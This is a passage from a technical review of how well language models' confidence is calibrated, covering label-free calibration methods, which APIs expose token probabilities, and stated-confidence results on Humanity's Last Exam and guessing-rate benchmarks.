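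DACA's results vary a lot between studies. For the same Gemma model on MMLU, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an ECE of 0.168 with DACA and 0.052 with a temperature fitted on labels, so a good temperature existed but DACA did not find it. They propose another method, Dual-Align, which also compares how the two models' predictions develop from layer to layer. Its ECE was 0.052, the same as with labels.

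The original DACA paper found that DACA worked about as well on MMLU as fitting a temperature with labels. For Gemma 3 12B, DACA reduced ECE from 0.237 to 0.086, and labels reduced it to 0.097. But the paper fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, and MMLU's validation set has only about 27 questions per subject, too few to fit a temperature reliably. DACA's advantage in this test is real, but it applies to operators who have very few labels.

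### When the reference can help

Comparing two models can reveal an error even without any right answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two forecasters who predict whether an investment will double in value. One says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, an average of 40%. The other always says 50% and is known to be calibrated. The investment must therefore double half the time, so the first forecaster is too low on average, and correction can begin before anyone sees an outcome. The paper proves that an improvement is guaranteed only when the two sets of forecasts could not both be calibrated.

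This approach depends on the base model being well calibrated. The researchers tested three tuned models with about 8 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA and a corrected subset of MMLU. Expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.177 without correction, 0.090 with DACA, 0.069 with their own method, which adjusts each level of confidence separately, and 0.051 with temperature scaling using labels. DACA reduced ECE only from 0.169 to 0.167 for Ministral 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, where the base model was a poor standard to match because its own ECE was 0.135.

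The reference can be a base model other than the tuned model's own. Luo and colleagues used three small, unrelated base models to choose a temperature for GPT-4o on MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated reference gave the best result. DACA can therefore be used with a closed model if the developer shows the option probabilities. BaseCal's linear map needs the hidden states, and its rescoring needs a base model with the same tokenizer.

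### What a temperature leaves unrepaired

DACA and SupportCal both rescale the tuned model's scores with a single temperature, so they barely change how its answers rank. DACA lowers the confidences, so fewer answers pass a fixed threshold. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy rose among the answers that passed, but a stricter threshold on the original scores would have a similar effect.

Rescoring can change the ranking because the base model's probabilities differ from the tuned model's. It seems to have improved the ranking on MMLU, where the average Brier score was 0.155 for rescoring and 0.177 for DACA. The small difference in calibration between the two methods cannot account for that gap. Rescoring gives an answer a low score when the base model would have chosen another option, so it works like a second opinion. There was no sign of such a gain on TriviaQA, where the average Brier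 score was 0.182 for rescoring and 0.183 for temperature scaling with labels. The evidence on ranking is indirect because Tan and colleagues do not report AUROC.

### Reasoning models

The BaseCal paper does not test answers that follow long reasoning. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested base-model confidence on such answers and found it poorly calibrated. This is to be expected whether or not the base model is given the reasoning. If it is, the final answer usually follows from the text just before it, so the base model will be nearly certain of the answer even if the reasoning is unsound. If it is not, the base model has to judge an answer that it could not have predicted from the question alone, and the theory does not predict calibration in that case.

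Zollo and colleagues propose a substitute that needs neither labels nor a base model. For each of a few hundred questions, the reasoning model answers twice, and the operator records whether the two answers agree. A curve that can only rise then converts the token probability into the observed rate of agreement. After that, one answer per question is enough. A second version first trains a small classifier on the hidden states to predict agreement. These are averages over 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set:

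| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, fitted to agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on agreement (five answers per question) | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Classifier trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

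Fitting to agreement corrected the scale of the probabilities but not their ranking, as temperature scaling does. Sampling 100 answers ranked them far better than any other method, but few operators would accept drawing that many samples for every question. Both versions learn agreement rather than truth, so a model that repeats its mistakes will still look confident. The fitted curve transferred poorly between sets of mathematics questions, where its ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the unadjusted probabilities.

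### Base models that have already seen instruction data

All of these methods treat the base model as a record of the probabilities before post-training. That is less true than it used to be. *Position* (2025) describes how some developers split pretraining in two and finish with "mid-training" on a smaller, usually specialized set of texts. The developers of InfiR, a small reasoning model, trained what they call their base model on 900 billion tokens of text and then on 40 billion more, chosen to bridge the gap between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. According to *InfiR* (2025), the second set included text that a language model had generated and a reward model had filtered.

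Outsiders often cannot tell how much model-generated text a base model was trained on. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text.

Such data doesn't necessarily ruin calibration, because the model still learns by predicting the next token. But if a reward model that scores confident answers higher selects the text, the base model could pick up the same bias. A base model trained on many examples that each have one short right answer might also become overconfident on other questions, as Llama 1 did when He and colleagues fine-tuned it on answer letters. So far the damage looks limited. In Kong and colleagues' tests on MMLU questions, the base version of Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, had an ECE of 0.031,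 compared with 0.127 for the tuned version.

Kong and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to check that the base model is better calibrated than the tuned model. An operator should repeat this check for each new release and each kind of question, since Ministral's base model had an ECE of 0.053 on the MMLU questions and 0.135 on CommonsenseQA. The operator could also use the same labels to fit a temperature directly, which would probably work better than relying on the base model if there are a few hundred labels from the right kind of question.

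## What can be observed in deployed models

Most operators use a commercial model through its developer's API, so they can only use methods that work with the data the API returns. OpenAI's most capable reasoning models return no token probabilities, and Google seems to have withdrawn them from its newer models. For these models, outsiders have to rely on the text of the answer, repeated samples, and any confidence estimate included in the output.

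### Which interfaces return token probabilities

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities when a model reasons before answering. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide. An operator who wants token probabilities therefore has to use a weaker model with reasoning turned off.

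Some earlier models had the same restriction. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message blocking log probabilities for reasoning models. Turning reasoning off may not make them available. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another forum post, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reports getting an empty list of log probabilities whenever the interface forced the output into a fixed format. This is one user's report, but a tool that reads a label is likely to use a fixed format.

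Google's position is less clear. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the two newer models did not. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that the omission was intended for all version 3 models. LossFunctionary got a similar reply about a newer interface to Gemini in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

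Yet Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still lists the setting, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token and no restriction by model. The developer's failed requests support the forum reply, though such replies are usually weaker evidence than a reference page. Neither source establishes whether Gemini 4 supports the setting, so an operator can send a test request to check.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface through which software written for OpenAI's models can call Claude. The interface ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves the log probability field in the response empty. Anthropic lists several features available only through Claude's own interface, such as summaries of the model's reasoning, but token probabilities are not among them.

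Interfaces that do return probabilities give only part of the distribution. The 20 most likely tokens are plenty for a question with four lettered options, but entropy depends on every token. Suppose the top 20 tokens have 97% of the probability. The other 3% adds 0.11 nats to the entropy if one token has all of it, and 0.45 nats if 100,000 tokens share it equally. The settings that OpenAI and Google document return probabilities only for the tokens a model generates, not for those in the prompt, so a perplexity filter for incoming prompts needs an open model to score them.

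### The last token after a chain of reasoning

Even if a developer released the final answer's token probability for a reasoning model, it would be a poor measure of confidence, just as the label's probability is in a guard model that reasons first. Let q be the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. The model's overall probability for the answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

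p(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) p(a | q, r)

The interface would return only the last factor, p(a | q, r), for the reasoning the model wrote in that run. Suppose the reasoning ends in answer A in 60% of runs, B in 30% and C in 10%. Once the model has written "so the answer must be B", it gives B a probability of perhaps 0.99, and it would do the same for A or C if the reasoning had ended there. Only repeated runs would reveal the other conclusions. This fits the tests by Zollo and colleagues, where the probability of the final answer was worse calibrated than that of the whole response.

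Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that researchers should measure calibration over the whole chain of reasoning, because an overconfident early mistake often leads to a wrong answer. Outsiders can't do this with most closed models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes an interface that returns reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic's interface can return a summary of the reasoning, but the summary is new text, so its wording does not show how probable the original reasoning was.

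Turning reasoning off to get the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the model's accuracy and calibration may be quite different when it reasons.

### What an outsider can still run

An outside user cannot run any method that needs a closed model's activations or its base checkpoint. The table shows how this affects the tools and replacements described so far.

| Method | What it needs | Usable when the interface returns only text? |
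| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention by token probability, P(True) | Probabilities of output tokens | No |
| Temperature scaling, DACA | Probabilities of all the answer options | No |
| Probe on the model itself | Activations | No |
| BaseCal | A base model with the same tokenizer | No |
| Semantic entropy, agreement between samples | Several answers to each question | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Text | Yes |
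| Perplexity filter, guard model, probe on an observer model | Text and a separate open model | Yes |

Sampling is still possible, but the newest interfaces make it more expensive. In its migration guide, Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to stop requesting several answers in a single request. For Gemini models that allow this, Google charges for the prompt only once. With a prompt of 5,000 tokens, ten separate requests use 50,000 input tokens instead of 5,000, before any discount for repeated text. The operator also pays for ten rounds of reasoning.

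Operators have also lost some control over the temperature. Claude 4.7 and later models reject values below 1, and Anthropic's compatibility interface reduces anything higher to 1. A temperature of 1 suits methods that measure agreement between answers, because the theory of semantic calibration concerns samples at that temperature, but operators can't raise it to expose repeated errors. Google advises developers to remove the setting because Gemini manages its own sampling. If Google changed how Gemini samples, the agreement between answers could change too, and a threshold fitted earlier might no longer work.

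Gemini 4 also does not allow prefilled model turns, so an operator cannot insert an answer as if the model had written it and then ask for its confidence in that answer. The operator can still put the answer in the user's turn, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend anyway.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of stated confidence in commercial models comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, which is based on the confidence the model states with each answer.

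This calibration error is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE. It squares the gap in each confidence bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. Two equally large bins with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 give an ECE of 0.30 and an RMS error of 0.36.

The April 2025 figures below come from Scale AI's comparison of OpenAI models. The February 2026 figures are also Scale's, as reproduced in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column divides the calibration error by the share of wrong answers.

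| Model | Date | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error divided by share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | April 2025 | 13.4% | 80 | 0.92 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 18.1% | 57 | 0.70 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 0.70 |
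| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 0.92 |
| Most accurate entry | Latest | 54.8% | 39 | 0.86 |
| Second most accurate entry | Latest | 46.5% | 20 | 0.37 |

When the benchmark first appeared, Scale found calibration errors above 80 with accuracy below 10%. The errors have since fallen a lot, but much of the fall comes from higher accuracy. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, which would give it a 1 in the last column. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was as overconfident as o3-mini.

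Progress has also been uneven, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its stated confidence is reliable. OpenAI's o3's average stated confidence was 55%, compared with 93% for o1, but the later and more accurate GPT-5 Pro had a larger calibration error than o3. On the latest leaderboard, the second and third entries have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% but calibration errors of 20 and 51.

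These figures are approximate. For o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, the calibration error is about two or three points smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which would be impossible if both were calculated from the same answers.

A bigger problem is that the way the organizers chose the questions exaggerates overconfidence. They considered a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. If the organizers keep only those 20, its accuracy is 0% and its calibration error is 80 percentage points. The effect is largest for the models used to filter the questions, so part of the improvement since early 2025 may be due to newer models not being used for filtering.

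Mistakes in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this finding.

For these reasons, the benchmark is better for comparing current models than for predicting how overconfident a model will be on ordinary questions. It also doesn't show whether models tend to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, which an abstention rule depends on.

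### Guessing when the model does not know

Guessing rates, such as those that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes, measure behaviour rather than calibration. A guessing rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions:

- The first answers all the others too, gets 4 of those 40 right, and states 10% confidence in each of the 40 guesses. If it states 100% for the answers it knows, it is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100%.
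- The second declines 36 of the others and gives wrong answers to 4, with 100% confidence in everything it answers. Its guessing rate is only 10%, but it is overconfident.

The second model is safer for someone who reads only the answers. An operator using the first model could set a threshold on stated confidence and release only the 60 right answers. A low guessing rate can also mean fewer useful answers, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

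### Calibration in model reports and benchmark scores

Developers publish little that would fill these gaps. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed technical reports and model cards for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The documents for all nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none report calibration, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The researchers call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

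Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame this neglect for the loss of calibration in training. They take part of their argument from Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that benchmarks reward guessing by scoring "I don't know" as zero. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p on average and declining scores zero, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers scores 60% if it declines the rest and about 70% if it guesses them at random.

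The use of accuracy benchmarks explains guessing better than it explains miscalibration. A model could guess on every question, state 25% confidence in each guess and lose nothing, because these benchmarks don't score stated confidence. Token probabilities are affected, however, because a reward for correctness alone favours putting nearly all the probability on the best guess. The review of model reports shows that developers neglect calibration in their public reports, but the evidence that training harms calibration comes from comparisons of base and tuned models.

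Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark and leaderboard to report calibration alongside accuracy, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam is a partial test of this idea. It gives a calibration figure for most models, but Scale Labs ranks them by accuracy, and the new entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 has no calibration figure. The uneven results since 2025 suggest that reporting calibration puts little pressure on developers to improve it when it doesn't affect the ranking.

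Kalai and colleagues would instead change the score so that it penalizes a confident error more than declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining scores 0, answering gives a better expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Developers could not ignore this as easily as a separate column, but it would only reward models for answering above that threshold and declining below it. A model would lose no points for treating an 80% chance and a 99% chance alike. Ranking models by the Brier score of their stated confidence would also reward distinguishing between them.
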